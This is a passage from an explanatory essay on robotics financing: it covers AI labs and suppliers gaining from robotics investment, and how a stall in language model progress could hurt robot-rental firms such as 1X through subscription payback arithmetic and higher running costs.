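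Some of the money is just moving elsewhere. OpenAI leased 200,000 square feet in the San Francisco Bay Area for robotics in March and advertised many more robotics jobs in September. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is also hiring. Companies that make robot bodies and parts may also gain if any company's model can run their hardware. 中财网's *GPT-6.2 Astra能力跃升 具身智能商业化加速* (2026) summarizes research notes from Chinese brokers, who expect better general models to increase demand for components. Several recommend shares in suppliers, including a maker of strain wave reducers. If those suppliers can raise money more easily, they can expand before the gearbox shortage begins.

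If language models stalled, companies with specialized models would have less reason to fear replacement, which should make them easier to fund. But investors value the whole sector partly on the expectation of rapid progress, and if they stopped expecting it, they would probably sell their shares in robot makers along with the rest.

A company that rents out robots would suffer most, because it pays for each robot up front and recovers the money through monthly fees. Suppose that half of the 10,000 people who booked a NEO choose the $499 subscription and that each robot costs 1X the full $20,000 to build. Those 5,000 robots would cost $100 million and bring in about $2.5 million a month, so 1X would need more than three years to recover the money, even before paying any operators. Without investors or lenders, 1X would have to sell robots outright and build them more slowly. It would then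 have fewer robots collecting data in homes, just when specialized models depended on that data most.

A stall could also raise running costs. A reader of the post by Roodman and Bye pointed out that AI companies make large losses, so investors are in effect paying part of their customers' bills. If that support ended, a robot that relied on a general model in a data center could cost more to run, even as chips got cheaper.
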